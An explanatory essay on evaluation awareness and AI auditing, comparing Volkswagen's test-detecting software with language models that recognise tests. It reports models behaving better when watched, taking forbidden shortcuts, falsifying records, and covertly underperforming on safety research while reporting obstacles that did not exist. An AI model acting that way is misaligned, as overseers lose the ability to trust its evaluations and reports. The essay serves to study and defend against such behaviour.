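Past behaviour is a poor guide to future behaviour if a system can detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

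Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* lists the clues the software used to detect a test, including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. Repeating the official test a thousand times would have measured emissions under test more precisely without revealing what the cars emitted on the road.

The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says that regulators began investigating after researchers at West Virginia University raised questions about emissions from Volkswagen's cars. The company admitted what it had done when the regulators demanded an explanation. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the EPA then told carmakers it would no longer rely on laboratory tests alone.

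### Language models that recognise tests

Volkswagen installed its software deliberately, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can search that text for remarks that a task looks like a test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that remarks by OpenAI's o3 model about being tested affected how often it misbehaved. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces the origin of these remarks. During one part of o3's training, the share of safety tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no safety tests.

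Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 746 test transcripts and real conversations and asked them to identify the tests. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. Because the models were told to look for tests, the result doesn't show whether they think about tests unprompted. The real conversations came from public sources, which may differ from a company's ordinary traffic.

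Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, and researchers have found conflicting results:

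- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of test recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then misbehaved more often in some staged scenarios.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of openly available models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers.
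- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did better in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

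The difference seems to depend on what a model guesses the test is about. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling them that they were in a test had no significant effect, but telling them the right or wrong purpose did. Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests to real work only approximately, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

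Searching a model's reasoning won't find every case where it recognised a test, because it can do so without writing it down. In one staged task in OpenAI's post, later training cut falsification of records from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight or rewards from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing about being watched.

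### Which evaluations this weakens

Suppose an advice tool gives harmful advice in 5% of the cases it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. It recognises 80% of staged tests and mistakes 20% of real cases for tests. Graders will find harmful advice in about 1% of staged cases, however many they run, but patients will get it in 4% of real cases.

| Evaluation | How much test recognition weakens it | Reason |
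|---|---|---|
| Staged scenarios | Most | Invented details can give the test away |
| Test accounts | A lot | Scripted accounts may not behave like people |
| Old cases replayed through a new version | Somewhat | The cases are real, but simulated replies can contain inconsistencies |
| Grades for a random sample of real advice | Little | The system gave the advice before anyone chose it for grading |
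| Outcomes of real use | Least | Real people received the advice |

Apollo Research ran into this problem in January 2026, when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo cited the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". That claim is too broad for measures of outcomes in real use, because patients still benefit if a tool treats them well because it misclassifies their cases as tests.

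A trial can still mislead if the tool can distinguish trial patients from later ones. Evaluators should therefore run the tool through the ordinary records system, keep any mention of the trial out of its input text, and continue to measure outcomes after the trial ends. An operator can also recognise an audit and behave better while it lasts, which is another reason to draw samples from before it began.

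Staged tests are still useful for comparing versions and for situations too dangerous or rare to wait for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) uses them alongside monitoring of real use and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. But versions are harder to compare when the newer one is better at detecting tests, because that alone could improve its score.

Researchers sometimes notice a problem in real use and then measure it with a staged test. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who were using the model for safety research when they noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. Their automatic monitors had not flagged most of this as misconduct. They then gave the model matched coding tasks and found that it completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task description mentioned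 safety research and 16% when it mentioned improving AI capabilities. One of the researchers said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

### Advice that nobody can check in time

Some advice can't be judged by its results because the results come too late. A tool might advise 40-year-olds on preventing heart disease at 70, or tell a city where to build flood defences that should last a century. If experts also can't follow the reasoning, the people in charge must either accept advice they don't understand or give up whatever benefit it offers.

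A tool's good record on questions that people can check is only partly reassuring. Suppose 80% of its advice is on such questions, and 90% of that advice is right. If nobody can check the remaining 20%, the tool's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. The questions that people can't check are probably also harder.

An evaluator can narrow the uncertainty in several ways:

- Test the tool on old decisions whose results are now known, provided that the results weren't in its training data.
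- Check the parts of the argument that people can verify, such as sources, measurements and calculations.
- Ask the tool for predictions about the next few months that would be wrong if its reasoning were wrong, and score them as they come due.
- Ask experts to make their own recommendations before they see the tool's.

Correct facts and accurate short-term predictions don't establish that the advice is right. An argument can contain a hundred correct facts and one bad assumption, and short-term predictions have the same weakness as other early outcomes. The decision therefore depends on what happens if the advice is wrong. If following it would save a city 10 million and a mistake would cost 500 million, the city should follow it only if the chance of a mistake is below about 2%. If the city can't support a figure that low, it should try the advice on a small scale or choose a safer option.

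### Can outsiders audit a system without opening it?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only send a system questions and read its answers. A system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their choices can bias the results. No finite number of questions can guarantee safety without further assumptions. With only this access, auditors also can't examine a model separately from the filters around it, and they get unreliable explanations and few clues about how to fix a fault.

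White-box access lets auditors examine and modify a model's internals, so they can search for failures more efficiently and retrain a copy of the model to see whether dangerous abilities resurface. It can also provide stronger evidence that a failure is absent. For example, asking a chatbot questions can reveal that it panders to its users' politics, but can't rule that out. If nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

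Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, disagreed with them on her blog, mathbabe. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), she says she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people, rather than guessing at inputs. She thinks an audit should determine whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find the cause. An auditor who was also paid to fix faults would have a conflict of interest. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't mind what its reasoning looks like.

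This disagreement is partly about what counts as black-box access. The historical data that O'Neil uses come from operators, often because a regulator insists, and an outsider who can only query the system doesn't have them. Casper and colleagues would probably count some of those records as information beyond black-box access. Both sides therefore have reason to demand more than the ability to send queries.

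O'Neil's approach works well for harms that are common and visible in records, such as the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the American health-care score, but badly for failures that haven't happened yet. If a particular phrase would make a model give lethal advice and nobody has typed that phrase, the historical data contain no sign of the danger.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs and says the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". Later evidence that language models can recognize tests makes that claim hard to defend for them, at least when auditors write the questions themselves. O'Neil's records of real use are much less vulnerable to this problem.

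### What can stand in for missing evidence

When evaluators can't measure a rare risk, they can still reduce the damage it would do. The table shows the effect of two safeguards on the bad bet from the start of this section. The first, a limit, reduces the largest possible loss from 2 million to 500,000 but also gives up a tenth of the gain. The second is a way to undo decisions. Staff catch 80% of disasters early enough to reverse 90% of the damage, which cuts the expected loss by 72%.

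| Expected result per use | If the risk is one in a million | If it is five in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | −1 | −9 |
| Limit on losses | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| Decisions that staff can undo | +0.44 | −1.8 |
| Both | +0.76 | +0.2 |

With both safeguards, the recommender is worth using even if the risk is five times the highest estimate, and the evaluator didn't need to learn anything new about the risk to reach this conclusion.

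Operators can limit what the system may decide on its own. A clinic could block any dose above the normal maximum unless a pharmacist approves it, and a feed's operator could require a person to check a post before it is shown to more than a million people. Something other than the model has to enforce the limit, because a faulty model may be wrong about whether the limit applies. When one model advises everyone, limiting each decision isn't enough. A health service could also cap how many patients may change treatment in a week on the model's advice, so that someone can notice a shared mistake before it reaches everybody.

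Some recommendations can be followed in stages or reviewed early, while a mistake can still be reversed. A hospital can start a new treatment at a low dose, a court can review a detention after two days, and a city can build the first section of a flood wall before committing to the rest. Waiting can also do harm, and it helps only if the harm from the recommendation shows during the waiting period. The 80% in the example also needs testing, which the operator could do by planting harmless mock errors and counting how many the staff catch.

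Someone with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such signs in all six models it examined, although a model may not act on the distinction. A more direct check is to run the same staged test twice, once normally and once with those internal signals suppressed. If harmful advice rises from 1% to 4% when they are suppressed, the model probably behaved better in the normal run because it recognized the test. A third run, with unrelated signals of the same strength suppressed, is also needed because any interference might make a model behave badly.

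If the harm rate doesn't rise, the inspector may have suppressed the wrong signals. Casper and colleagues accept that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has yet thoroughly analysed a large model. Inspection therefore justifies relaxing a limit slightly but not removing it.

Developers often refuse access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants, or run their tests remotely without being able to copy the model. A clinic that rents a model can't arrange this alone, but a health service that buys for hundreds of clinics could make such access a condition of the contract.
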